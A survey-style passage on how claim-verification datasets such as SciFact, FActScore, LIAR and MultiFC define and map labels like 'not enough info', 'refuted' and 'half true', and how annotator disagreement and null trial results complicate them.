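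To test whether such features of language cause disagreement in general, a team member trained in linguistics sorted 384 items by the kind of inference they require. Agreement was lowest for vague wording, then for claims that leave out a condition such as the country, then for conclusions that are only probable. The length of the claim or the evidence had no significant effect. Together, all the factors explained 37% of the variation in agreement. Ambiguity is therefore a cause of disagreement, but most of the variation remains unexplained. The categories also rest largely on one person's judgement. On the 20 items that two people sorted, kappa was 0.67.

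Annotators who reached different verdicts often relied on different sentences, as Aly and colleagues also found in FEVEROUS. Agreement on which sentences counted as evidence had an alpha of 0.264 among all annotators of a passage and 0.565 among those who chose the same verdict.

A program trained on soft labels outputs three shares, $\hat{y}_l$, and Glockner and colleagues score it by how closely they match the annotators' shares:

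$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_l \left|\hat{y}_l - y_l\right|$$

On the Gibraltar claim, a model that answers NEI with complete confidence scores 0.57, and only one that reproduces the annotators' split scores 1. Over the test set, a model trained on single labels averaged 0.765 and one trained on vote shares averaged 0.826. Part of this gain comes from being less confident, since adjusting the first model's confidence after training raised its score to 0.783.

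*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) raises a good objection to scoring programs this way. Such measures show whether a model's output matches the spread of human opinion, but not whether it leads to good decisions. An editor deciding whether to print the skunk claim gets limited help from knowing that 71% of annotators rejected it, and might mistake that figure for a 71% chance that the claim is false. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training on soft labels because a model that learns only from majority votes learns to be certain about ambiguous cases.

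The stronger argument for publishing vote shares is practical. Anyone can turn AmbiFC's votes into a majority label, or merge refuted and NEI, but nobody can recover three labels from a file that records only "not supported". Vote shares require at least five annotators for each contested item, and even with five, one person's mistake moves a share by 20 percentage points. Glockner and colleagues also use a looser score that accepts every label with at least 20% of the votes, so one mistaken vote out of five can make an extra label count as correct.

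### Does the source back the text?

Programs that check text written by language models mostly use two labels, as HoVer does. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people and split the answers into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each. Freelancers marked every relevant fact as supported or not supported by English Wikipedia. A system's FActScore is the percentage of these facts that Wikipedia supports. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers, 71.5%.

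Min and colleagues argue that truthfulness should depend on a source that users trust, so they ask whether that source supports the text, not whether a fact is true in general. They also rejected a label for partial support, because people would disagree about what counts as partial, and split the sentences into smaller facts instead. Where two freelancers labelled the same facts, they agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on which system generated the text.

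The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, keeps that assumption. AmbiFC's claims are about as short as atomic facts, yet its annotators disputed many of them. Biographies suit the assumption better than most subjects because they consist of specific dates, jobs and places, which is partly why Min and colleagues chose them, so their agreement figures may not carry over to text about law or medicine.

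*MiniCheck* (2024) applied the two-way choice to a wider range of text. It introduced LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten existing datasets in which people had judged statements, mostly model-written, against documents such as news articles, interviews and web pages. The collection has no label for contradiction because contradictions are rare in it. *MiniCheck* also presented a small checking model that was as accurate as GPT-4 at a four-hundredth of the cost. Cost matters because one short biography in the FActScore data contains 26 to 41 facts, so comparing each with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks.

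Two labels are enough for many users when there is one source and the text is supposed to stay within it. If a meeting summary includes a decision that isn't in the transcript, the user should delete it whether the transcript contradicts it or never mentions it. Two labels work less well when there are several sources. In LLM-AggreFact, a claim counts as supported if at least one document supports it. Given the newspaper cutting from 1920 and the town guide that puts the bakery's opening in 1931, a checker that follows this rule will report the 1920 claim as supported without showing the conflict.

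"Not supported" also means different things in different parts of the collection. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdict on 30,400 LLM-AggreFact items and analysed the 24,100 explanations whose verdict matched the recorded label. The share of items whose verdict depended on missing evidence ranged from under 1% in one set of news summaries to over 70% in a set of fact-checked chatbot answers. Dropping the mismatches probably removed many of the hardest items, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend finer labels, including the "partial support" label that Min and colleagues had avoided.

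### When silence counts as an error

The two-way label causes trouble when people read "not supported" as "false". Min and colleagues chose their label carefully, but they also describe commercial models as "riddled with errors", and their analysis shows that some of these errors are only gaps in Wikipedia. They examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts. A sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. They called another seven "page-level contradiction", often because Wikipedia didn't mention something that it should have if the fact were true. Two of these seven are that the silent-film actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra*, although neither her page nor the film's mentions the other, and that the actor Kang Ji-hwan has given money to charity. A missing film credit is some reason to doubt the first claim, but a biography can easily omit charitable donations.

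*LLMpedia* shows how much can depend on keeping refuted claims separate from NEI. The project had gpt-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, then had a second model check claims from a random sample of 1,000 articles against Wikipedia. Where Wikipedia had a page on the subject, the average article had 68.4% of its claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% NEI. With two labels, about 32% would be "not supported", and anyone who took that as the share of false claims would get a figure about 26 times the refuted rate.

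To keep missing evidence from being treated as contradiction, the checking model's instructions state the relevant rule and give three worked examples. A program also changes refuted to NEI whenever the model's explanation contains a phrase such as "does not mention", which affected 2.3% of the refuted verdicts. Refuted was still the least reliable label. A human expert reviewed 33 verdicts of each kind on Wikipedia evidence and agreed with 82% of the refuted verdicts, 88% of the supported and 94% of the NEI. HoVer's annotators also had trouble distinguishing refuted from NEI.

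*LLMpedia* goes too far in treating the NEI claims as knowledge that Wikipedia doesn't cover. Its articles start from a single subject, and each one suggests further subjects. Between the first step and the sixth, the NEI share rose from 4% to 43%, while the refuted share never exceeded 2%. The model may know more than Wikipedia about obscure subjects. But invented claims would produce the same pattern, because Wikipedia rarely contains a sentence that contradicts an invented detail about a minor figure. If the verdicts are otherwise right, three labels put the share of false claims between 1.2% and about 32%, while two labels would give only the upper figure.

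The same uncertainty appears when models work from a source text. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) adds a "Not Sure" category, mostly for sentences that require outside knowledge to verify. Of the sentences GPT-5 wrote, 6% were unfaithful to the source and 16% were Not Sure. A checker with only two labels could therefore report an unfaithfulness rate anywhere from 6% to 22%, depending on how it labels the Not Sure sentences.

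### Auditing the benchmarks

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how many benchmark labels are wrong or open to dispute. They drew on 14 datasets, including HoVer, the scientific dataset SciFact and the components of LLM-AggreFact. Where a dataset had three labels, they merged the two negative ones. They first used a language model to remove uncheckable statements, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where nothing identifies "this". This removed about 42% of the items. After balancing the labels, they had 1,749 items.

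Each item took a person about four minutes to read closely, so Seo and colleagues used models to find the suspicious ones. Four large language models gave a verdict and their reasoning on every item. When a model contradicted the recorded label, three automated judges examined its reasoning for completeness, logic and faithfulness to the document. All three approved the reasoning for 344 items. Two members of the team read each of these and decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether any point was debatable. When both found nothing debatable, they classed the recorded label as wrong if they agreed that the reasoning was correct, and the model as wrong if they agreed that it was incorrect. They classed everything else as ambiguous.

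Seo and colleagues found 117 mislabelled items, or 6.7% of the 1,749, and 159 ambiguous ones, or 9.1%. Only 68 of the 344 disputes were plain mistakes by a model. They warn against applying the combined 16% to the full datasets, because they had filtered and rebalanced the items first. The true share could well be higher, since the filter had already removed many unclear statements and nobody reread the items on which all four models agreed with the label. HoVer had a slightly smaller share of ambiguous items than average, with 19 out of 300.

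The most common kind of ambiguity, at 38%, was a document that gives only partial or indirect information. Others came from wording, rounding, or outside knowledge, such as whether a reader knows that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. Most of the corrections changed "not supported" to "supported", which suggests that annotators had overlooked evidence, as FEVER's annotators did. The method may exaggerate this pattern, because most of the models tended to label ambiguous items "supported" when given no examples, and human readers saw an item only if a model had produced an argument against its label.

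Cleaning the data changed the ranking of nine checking models. MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version ranked second on the original labels, with a macro-F1 of 73.4, and fifth on the cleaned ones, with 81.2. OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second, and its score rose from 72.7 to 85.4. Seo and colleagues excluded the four models that had flagged the items from this ranking to avoid favouring them. However, they kept closely related models, including o1, which is related to o3-mini, one of the four, so some bias towards models that reason alike probably remains.

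On the ambiguous items, scored against the original labels, o1 had a macro-F1 of 9.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had 13.5. Coin-flipping would score about 50. Seo and colleagues suspect the scores are low because the datasets follow different conventions for unclear cases. The selection also explains much of the result, since an item could enter this group only if a strong model had rejected its label. Agreement between models doesn't depend on the labels, so it is better evidence that these items are hard to classify. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same answer on 85.3% of the cleaned items and on 69.2% of the ambiguous ones.

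## SciFact and other datasets built from scientific papers

SciFact, one of the datasets in Seo and colleagues' audit, uses biomedical papers as evidence. These papers often report that a question is still open, a problem that Wikipedia articles seldom raise. In *Fact or Fiction*, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) built the dataset from 1,409 claims and 5,183 abstracts to help researchers make sense of findings. They called the task "claim verification" instead of "fact-checking" to separate it from work on disinformation.

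### Claims from citation sentences

To create SciFact's claims, Wadden and colleagues sampled articles with at least ten citations from well-regarded journals such as *Nature* and the *BMJ*, then collected sentences from other papers that cited them. Four researchers in scientific language processing and nineteen life-science students rewrote these sentences as short claims, each about a single finding. For example, one sentence recommends future studies of a signalling pathway in fat tissue and mentions in passing what genetic studies had revealed about the molecule IL-6. The resulting claim is "IL-6 signaling plays a major role in atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease."

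SciFact's claim writers did not see the abstract of the cited paper, so they could not know whether it would support or refute a claim. FEVER's claim writers, by contrast, worked from a sentence that could serve as evidence.

A citation normally credits a paper with a finding, so this method produces few claims that the cited paper refutes. To get some, an expert in language processing wrote negations of existing claims, mostly by reversing the direction of an effect, and skipped any claim that could only be negated with an obvious word such as "not". For example, the claim that a high microerythrocyte count protects against severe anaemia became a claim that it raises vulnerability to severe anaemia. Avoiding obvious negations seems to have worked, since a program that saw only the claims chose the right label 44.5% of the time, compared with about 41% for always answering "supported". The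 same kind of test gave a much larger gain on FEVER.

Annotators then labelled each pair of claim and cited abstract. They did not label the claim as true or false overall, because that takes a systematic review, in which a team of experts gathers and weighs all the studies on a question. An annotator who chose supported or refuted also had to mark every *rationale*, a minimal set of sentences from which an expert could reasonably draw the verdict. A second annotator independently labelled 232 of the pairs, and kappa was 0.75, slightly higher than FEVER's, as one would expect when both annotators read the same abstract.

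### What "no info" covers

SciFact's third label, "NoInfo", is for abstracts that do not settle the claim. This is the passage reading of NEI, applied to a short passage. Annotators found evidence in 63% of the cited abstracts. For many of the others, the evidence is probably in the body of the paper, since the citing scientists presumably had a reason to cite it. Wadden and colleagues used abstracts because they are faster to annotate and because earlier attempts to annotate full papers had produced low agreement.

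In SciFact, a claim is labeled NEI if none of its cited abstracts contains evidence. Of the 1,409 claims, 1,278 cite only one abstract, so the label usually depends on one annotator's reading of one abstract. In total, 556 claims are supported, 337 are refuted and 516 are NEI.

Programs, however, have to search all 5,183 abstracts, and the scorer treats every abstract that a claim does not cite as NEI too. SciFact assumes the corpus reading here, but nobody checked it. To limit the risk that uncited abstracts contain evidence, Wadden and colleagues took the extra abstracts from papers that the citing article mentions in a different paragraph. The article's authors knew of these papers and did not cite them for this finding, so the papers probably don't bear on it. A corpus of millions of papers would have included many with relevant evidence, and the scorer would have marked programs wrong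 for finding them.

SciFact's scoring also gives zero to a program that always answers NEI, which would earn a third of the points on FEVER. It uses an F1 score, which combines precision and recall in finding the abstracts that support or refute a claim. Correctly returning nothing for an NEI claim earns no points, though returning an abstract lowers precision. Wadden and colleagues' baseline reached an F1 of 46.5 when it had to search for the abstracts and 72.7 when it was given them. These scores count an abstract only if the program also picked out a complete rationale.

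### Where the evidence leaves the question open

Vladika and Matthes (2023), in *Scientific Fact-Checking*, surveyed six datasets and noticed that NEI had two meanings. In SciFact it marks claims for which none of the candidate abstracts has suitable evidence. In the other datasets, they wrote, it marks claims for which relevant evidence states or implies that too little is known to reach a reliable conclusion (the unsettled reading). The distinction is good, but the survey's grouping of the datasets is not quite right.

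Sarrouti, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2021) built HealthVer from the results of web searches about COVID-19, pairing 1,855 claims with research abstracts. Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2021), whose paper *MULTIVERS* presents a program tested on several of these datasets, write that HealthVer's NEI label goes to candidate abstracts without enough information to justify either verdict. The label therefore describes the passage, much as it does in SciFact. An abstract would get the label whether it reports an open question or is merely about something else.

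HealthFC fits the survey's description better, although it came out too late to be included. Vladika, Schneider and Matthes (2023) collected 750 everyday health claims that medical experts had labelled using systematic reviews and clinical trials. NEI means that the experts found this evidence inconclusive, whereas in SciFact it means only that one abstract did not settle the claim. It is the most common label in HealthFC, covering 433 claims (58%). Even so, Zerong and colleagues' relabelling showed that some of these claims lean towards refuted.

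*Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification* (2024) tested how well programs check claims with evidence from Wikipedia, medical papers and a web search. It left out the NEI claims because the label means in SciFact that the dataset's collection has no evidence, but in HealthFC that the trials have no conclusive evidence. SciFact's NEI label may be wrong when a program searches a different collection, because that collection may settle the claim. HealthFC's label would usually still hold, unless someone has since run a better trial.

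*MedFact* (2025), a Chinese dataset of medical claims, divides the third label in two. "Not Applicable" is for irrelevant evidence, and "Uncertain" is for evidence that is insufficient or does not clearly show whether the claim is true. "Uncertain" therefore covers both a study that never measured the outcome and one that measured it and got an unclear result.

COVID-Fact has no NEI label. Saakyan, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2021) took claims from posts on a strictly moderated Reddit forum, along with the sources the posts linked to, so each claim came with supporting evidence. A program then replaced important words to turn true claims into false ones that the same evidence refutes. This procedure does not produce claims that the evidence leaves open, so a program trained only on COVID-Fact gets no examples where the correct label is NEI. According to Vladika and Matthes, the procedure also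 produced some unusable examples.

### Half a million abstracts, mostly unread

*SciFact-Open* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2022) uses 279 of SciFact's test claims but enlarges the collection from about 5,000 abstracts to 500,000. That makes about 140 million pairs of claim and abstract, too many to read. Four programs searched for evidence, and trained annotators checked the 250 pairs on which each program was most confident of its verdict, 732 pairs in all. They found evidence in 251. Any pair that no annotator read counts as NEI.

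Wadden and colleagues tested this assumption on SciFact's original evidence. Their procedure would have found 171 of the 209 pairs known to contain evidence, or 82%. The share may well be lower for the new abstracts, because the programs had been developed on SciFact's small collection and agreed with one another much less about where the evidence was in the new abstracts.

A program can therefore lose points for finding correct evidence that the annotators never labeled. ARSJoint, which appeared after the annotation had ended, had an F1 of 71.2 on SciFact and 41.4 on SciFact-Open, where it got no credit for evidence that none of the other four programs had found. VerT5erini scored 36.4, but only 30.5 when Wadden and colleagues removed the evidence that it alone had contributed. A new program's score should be compared with scores recalculated in this way.

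Annotators also found that abstracts often answer a narrower or broader question than the claim asks. This was so for 91 of 206 pairs, or 44%. For the claim that teaching hospitals provide better care than non-teaching hospitals, one abstract reports longer survival in teaching centres for women with gynaecological cancer. SciFact-Open labels the pair supported, under rules that it takes over from FEVER:

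| The abstract | Label in SciFact-Open | Label if the claim is about every case |
|---|---|---|
| supports a special case of the claim | supported | NEI |
| supports a generalisation of the claim | NEI | supported |
| refutes a special case of the claim | NEI | refuted |
| refutes a generalisation of the claim | refuted | NEI |

The rules make sense for claims that something happened at least once. If Obama visited France, he visited a country in the EU. For claims about every case the rules reverse, as the last column shows, because one exception refutes such a claim but one instance cannot establish it. Scientific claims are often about every case or about an average, which a single special case can neither prove nor refute. SciFact-Open's annotators wrote a revised claim for each mismatched pair, here that teaching hospitals provide better *gynaecological cancer* care. The revised claim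 seems to me more useful than the label, which alone would mislead a reader who took "better care" to mean care in general.

Of the 81 claims with at least two relevant abstracts, 16 had one abstract that supports the claim and another that refutes it, often because the two abstracts addressed different special cases. Labeling each claim-abstract pair can record this conflict. A single label for the claim would either hide it or have to be NEI, used to mean that the evidence is unsettled.

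### When a trial finds no difference

The second abstract on teaching hospitals concludes that teaching status on its own does not seem to improve or worsen patients' outcomes "markedly". SciFact-Open labels this pair refuted. The finding is a null result, meaning the study looked for a difference and did not find a clear one. Null results are common in medicine, and the three labels do not fit them well.

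Suppose that two trials compare a drug with a placebo. In the small trial, 25 of 50 patients recover on the drug and 20 of 50 on the placebo. In the large one, 2,025 of 5,000 recover on the drug and 2,000 of 5,000 on the placebo. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares that recover and $n$ is the number of patients in each group, the usual 95% confidence interval for the difference is

$$(p_1 - p_0) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

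This gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The range runs from 9 points worse on the drug to 29 points better in the small trial, and from 1.4 points worse to 2.4 points better in the large one. Both ranges include zero, so both abstracts could truthfully report "no significant difference in recovery".

Now take the claim "the drug works", and suppose doctors would prescribe the drug only if it helped at least 5 more patients in 100. The large trial rules out a benefit of that size, so it refutes the claim and supports the claim that the drug has no worthwhile effect. The small trial is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm, so both claims should be labeled NEI. An annotator who treats every null result as a refutation would mark "the drug works" as refuted by the small trial, even though its patients did somewhat better on the drug.

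The wording of the guidelines can also change the label for the large trial. The label would be NEI under HoVer's strict test for refuted, because a tiny benefit is still possible, but refuted under FEVER's looser test. Neither test specifies how large an effect must be to count, and neither does a claim such as "the drug works".

The published examples lean towards refuted. One SciFact claim is that low-saturated-fat diets harm the development of infants. The abstract reports that the development of children on such a diet was "at least as good as the control group", and the claim is labelled refuted. This is reasonable if the trial was big enough to detect harm, because the finding is then direct evidence against it. The refuted label is harder to defend for a HealthVer claim that ibuprofen worsens COVID-19 symptoms. The decisive sentence in the abstract is that "there is no supporting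 evidence to discourage the use of ibuprofen", which reports an absence of evidence and not a trial that found no harm. Annotators for *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of claims from fact-checking sites, were instructed to choose "not enough evidence" in this situation.

SciFact probably contains fewer hard cases of this kind than the literature does. Most of its negated claims reverse the direction of an effect, so an abstract that refutes one usually reports a clear effect in the opposite direction. A program can classify many of these claims correctly by detecting that "protects" contradicts "raises vulnerability", without judging whether a study was large enough.

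In *A dataset for evaluating clinical research claims in large language models*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) present CliniFact, a set of 1,970 claims derived from the hypothesis tests of 992 clinical trials. The labels are "evidence" (562 claims), "not enough information" (1,025) and "inconclusive" (383), with no label for contradicted claims. This suits the statistics, since a test that fails to show an effect does not by itself show that there is none. But under this scheme, even a very large trial with a null result cannot refute a claim.

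Doctors also find the choice difficult. *Decide less, communicate more* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied clinical experts as they checked claims from social media against clinical trials. The experts struggled even to connect the claims with trials, partly because the claims left out too much, and the paper calls the labels "inherently subjective". If a claim doesn't specify the dose, the kind of patient or the size of the effect, one trial can support it and another can refute it without either trial being wrong.

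### One dataset, two sets of labels

Two papers from late 2026 use SciFact with different labels because of how the dataset stores them. SciFact attaches a supported or refuted label to the evidence sentences for a claim. A claim without evidence sentences has no label, so anyone who uses the data has to decide what the missing label means.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) took it to mean NEI in *Stop or Clarify*, which compares programs that decide whether to search for more evidence or stop. They converted three datasets to one set of three labels. SciFact's 300 development claims, which are meant for tuning programs and not for the final test, became 124 supported, 64 refuted and 112 NEI, the same counts as in the 2020 paper.

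In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026) treated the blank as a missing label and dropped the claims. From the 809 training claims, they removed 77 that involve more than one abstract, then 284 that had no evidence, which left 296 supported and 152 refuted. The original training set had 304 NEI claims, so 20 of them must have been among the 77 removed first.

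| Use of SciFact | Supported | Refuted | NEI | Accuracy of always answering "supported" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, development claims | 124 | 64 | 112 | 41% |
| Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues, training claims | 296 | 152 | 0 | 66% |

Dropping the NEI claims is not unusual. *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) used only the 188 development claims that are supported (124) or refuted (64). *Improving Health Question Answering with Reliable and Time-Aware Evidence Retrieval* (2024) used HealthFC both ways, once with all 750 claims and once with the 327 that have a definite verdict. It named the two versions HealthFC-3 and HealthFC-2, a practice more papers could adopt.

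Dong and colleagues' best program was right on 71.3% of SciFact's claims, and three small open language models in the November study were right on 70% to 78%. These figures measure different things. Dong and colleagues' program had to search all 5,183 abstracts and could be right by answering NEI. The November models were given sentences from the correct abstract, and NEI was always the wrong answer on SciFact's claims.

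Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues wanted a test with three labels, so they took their NEI claims from CliniFact. They left out its 383 inconclusive claims, which came from trials that left a question open, because their programs had no label for them. All 152 refuted claims come from SciFact and all 1,025 NEI claims from CliniFact, so a program could learn to separate the two labels by recognising which dataset a text came from. The paper partly acknowledges this problem when it warns that differences between the datasets may explain some of its results.

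The missing NEI claims also affected the study's test of a cautious rule, which gives a definite verdict only when a language model and a smaller inference model agree, and otherwise answers NEI. On SciFact's claims the rule lowered accuracy by 17 to 19 points, because every disagreement became an error. On CliniFact's claims it lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues chose the inference model's decision rule and threshold by what worked best on SciFact development claims, which also lacked the NEI claims, and counted any NEI answer as a mistake. The chosen rule ignored the model's neutral score for each sentence. On the final benchmark, where half the claims are NEI, the model correctly identified only 5% of the NEI claims.

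## Journalists' ratings and their conversion to three labels

Annotators for FEVER and SciFact read the evidence and then chose a label. Datasets of political claims and internet rumours usually take their labels from journalists, who had already published verdicts on their own scales. To use these claims in a three-label test, researchers need a label mapping that assigns each verdict, including "half true", to one of the three labels.

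### What PolitiFact rates

The *Tampa Bay Times* started PolitiFact in 2007, and the Poynter Institute, a non-profit journalism organisation, now runs it. Its archive holds more than 25,000 fact-checks, according to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on fighting misinformation. The site rates statements on a six-step scale called the Truth-O-Meter. Adair (2013), in *Principles of PolitiFact*, defined the steps roughly as follows:

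| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, and nothing important is missing |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarifying or more information |
| Half True | Partly accurate, but omits important details or takes things out of context |
| Mostly False | Has some truth in it, but ignores critical facts that would change the impression |
| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |

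Most of these ratings depend on what the speaker left out. Suppose a bakery advertises that it has not failed a hygiene inspection since 2019, and the council's records show no failures because no inspector has visited since then. A FEVER annotator would label the claim supported, because the records support it. A PolitiFact editor would probably rate it Half True or lower, because the advertisement gives a false impression. The FEVEROUS test of whether a claim would mislead the reader is closer to the journalists' view.

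PolitiFact's editors also consider the comments before and after a statement, the question that prompted it and the point the speaker was trying to make. Few datasets record any of this. If a statement makes several assertions, the editors check each one and then rate the statement as a whole. Adair gives the example of a 2012 Obama advertisement claiming that Mitt Romney and his running mate Paul Ryan had both backed proposals to outlaw abortion even after rape or incest. The claim was accurate for Ryan but not for Romney, and PolitiFact rated it Half True.

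PolitiFact puts the burden of proof on the speaker, so it can give a low rating to a claim that nobody has disproved. In 2012 Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the US Senate, said someone had told him that Mitt Romney had paid no taxes for ten years. A reporter for the journalism site Nieman Lab pointed out that nobody could know whether this was true until someone produced evidence. PolitiFact rated the claim Pants on Fire. It gave the same rating to Donald Trump's claim that US gross domestic product is "never below zero". Official figures showed that growth had been negative 42 times in 68 years, so the evidence refutes Trump's claim, but under the corpus definitions Reid's claim is NEI.

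PolitiFact's scale has no rating for missing evidence, but some other newsrooms use one. Voice of San Diego's *Fact Check*, for example, has an "Unfounded" rating for statements without enough evidence.

At PolitiFact, a reporter proposes a rating and three editors vote on it, with two votes enough to decide, according to *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings* (2019) by WRAL, an American broadcaster that works with PolitiFact. They ask whether the statement is literally true, whether it can be read another way, whether the speaker proved it and how PolitiFact has treated similar statements before. In Reporters' Lab's *PolitiFact at 15* (2022), one of the people behind the Truth-O-Meter conceded that reducing a long article to a rating such as Half True is subjective. He defended it as a service to readers who won't read 1,000 words, and pointed to the research behind each rating.

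The meanings of PolitiFact's ratings have also shifted over time. PolitiFact defined Half True as accurate but incomplete in 2007, and simply as "partially accurate" in 2013. In 2011 it renamed Barely True to Mostly False after asking readers, who sent more than 850 emails and 1,000 Facebook posts, at least 95% of them in favour. Selby, writing for PolitiFact Texas, quoted one reader's complaint: "Saying that something is Barely True means that it is true."

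### LIAR: 12,836 statements and six ratings

*Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) introduced LIAR, a dataset built from PolitiFact's archive and the first collection of journalists' verdicts large enough to train programs on. Its statements date mostly from 2007 to 2016 and average 18 words. LIAR uses "barely true", the old name for the rating PolitiFact now calls Mostly False. Each rating has between 2,063 and 2,638 statements, except Pants on Fire, which has 1,050.

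Wang's programs had to predict the rating without any evidence, using the statement and sometimes details such as the speaker's party, job and previous ratings. The best program was right 27.4% of the time, compared with 20.8% for always giving the most common rating. Wang also reread a sample of PolitiFact's reports and agreed with their verdicts at a kappa of 0.82. This shows that the reports are convincing, but agreeing with a finished argument is easier than independently choosing the same one of six ratings.

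One label mapping in LIAR already changes what the label means. PolitiFact has a second scale, the Flip-O-Meter, for whether a politician has been consistent on an issue. Wang treated its ratings as duplicates and merged Full Flop into false, Half Flip into half true and No Flip into true. A senator who once opposed a tax and now supports it may therefore be labelled "false" without having said anything untrue. Adair had written that a flip rating is not a value judgement about the politician who changed position.

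### MultiFC: 165 labels

*MultiFC* (Augenstein et al., 2019) contains 34,918 claims from 26 English-language fact-checking websites and keeps the websites' own 165 labels, with between 2 and 27 per site. The *Washington Post* awards up to four Pinocchios, *Huffington Post* Canada rates how much baloney a claim contains, and the gossip site Gossip Cop gives scores from 0 to 10. Truth or Fiction uses 27 labels, including "grass roots movement!" PolitiFact has separate labels for campaign promises, including "stalled" and "in the works".

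Augenstein and colleagues merged labels within a site when they plainly meant the same thing, such as "distorts" and "distorts the facts". They did not map the labels of different sites onto one scale because there were so many labels, and because the sites' guidelines often didn't make clear how they corresponded. Some differences between sites seem minor. Of 202 claims that appeared more than once, 69 had different labels, but these were mostly close in meaning, such as "not true" and "mostly false". A coarse mapping would remove such disagreements with little loss of detail.

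Augenstein and colleagues trained a program to learn how the labels relate instead of mapping them by hand. The program represents each label as a list of numbers, and each claim with its evidence (extracts from ten web search results) as another. It then picks the label whose numbers best match the claim's, choosing only from the labels used by the site that rated the claim. During training, labels that sites use in similar ways can end up with similar numbers, so the program can apply what it learned from PolitiFact's 15,390 claims to a site with only 50.

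Sharing training data between sites raised average macro-F1 from 0.388, with a separate program for each site, to 0.448, and to 0.492 when the program also learned the relations between labels. The average counts every site equally, however small. The program scored 1.0 on Radio New Zealand's 21 claims, 0.276 on PolitiFact's statements and 0.097 on those from Snopes, a site that investigates rumours. Augenstein and colleagues found that on the sites with perfect scores, the wording of the claim often revealed the verdict.

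### Three mappings

Building a three-label test or merging dozens of datasets into one requires reducing the 165 labels to a smaller set. Three conversions show what happens to claims in the middle of the scale.

| Dataset | Supported | Refuted | Third label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snopes corpus | true, mostly true | false, mostly false | mixture, unproven, undetermined |
| PUBHEALTH, middle labels merged | true | false | mixture, unproven |
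| PUBHEALTH, unproven dropped | true | false | mixture |
| LIAR, as converted by Dong and colleagues | true, mostly true | barely true, false, pants on fire | half true |

Hanselowski and colleagues published the Snopes corpus in 2019, with 6,422 claims. "Mixture", Snopes's nearest equivalent to half true, becomes NEI in this conversion, along with "unproven" and "undetermined". NEI suits the last two because the available evidence does not settle those claims, but a mixture is a claim that Snopes has investigated and found partly right and partly wrong. After the conversion, readers cannot tell from an NEI label whether the fact-checker found plenty of evidence or almost none. Snopes also uses ratings such as "miscaptioned" and "scam", which describe kinds of deception and do not fit naturally into the three labels.

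PUBHEALTH, which Kotonya and Toni released in 2020, contains health claims from fact-checking sites and has four labels: true, false, mixture and unproven. Merging mixture and unproven gives three labels but loses the same information as in the Snopes corpus. The loss matters more in medicine. Suppose trials show that a supplement eases joint pain but does not repair cartilage. The claim that it does both is a mixture, and a doctor can tell a patient which half to believe. If nobody has tested the supplement, the claim is unproven, and the doctor has no evidence to report. Dropping the unproven claims and keeping mixture as the third label would make that label consistent, but it would no longer mean NEI, so scores would not be comparable with those on FEVER.

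Dong and colleagues made the most recent conversion of LIAR, which they used along with SciFact and FEVER. They took their 2,297 LIAR claims from LIAR2, a later version of the dataset, which is more than the 1,284 in LIAR's own validation set. The mapping gives 601 supported claims, 1,325 refuted and 371 NEI.

Arguably, a half-true claim belongs under the third label because it deserves neither of the other two. PolitiFact groups Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire together as its negative ratings, which is a good reason to map all three to refuted. However, its early definitions are evidence against this mapping, since it wrote in 2007 that a statement "can be half true or barely true without being false".

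Where "barely true" is placed has a large effect on the balance of labels. Based on Wang's counts for LIAR, Dong and colleagues' mapping would label between 40% and 49% of its statements as refuted. If "barely true" moved to NEI along with "half true", only 24% to 29% would be refuted.

Putting "half true" under NEI causes a more serious problem for this study. Dong and colleagues define NEI as evidence that is insufficient to support or refute the claim, and their program is meant to search until the evidence suffices. In the case of the advertisement about Romney and Ryan, a program that finds both men's positions has all the evidence it needs and should answer refuted, because the claim that *both* backed the proposals is false. With "half true" mapped to NEI, that answer counts as wrong, and a program that stopped early and answered NEI for lack of evidence would count as correct.

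The conversion also makes refuted the most common label, so a program that called every claim refuted would be right on 57.7% of them. Dong and colleagues' best program reached 65.4%, and all five systems they tested that can request more evidence scored 59.2%. The best program's macro-F1 of 0.527 is more informative than its accuracy, because always answering refuted would give a macro-F1 of about 0.24.

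### How journalists refute a claim

Evidence may not refute a claim even when PolitiFact rates it False. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) took 100 claims that PolitiFact or Snopes had rated mostly false or worse, and read the articles to see how the journalists had refuted them. They set aside 25 that depended on images, scam websites or similar material, leaving 75.

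| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that contradicts the claim itself | 20 | 26.7% |
| Showing that the claimant's reasoning or reading of a source was wrong | 35 | 46.7% |
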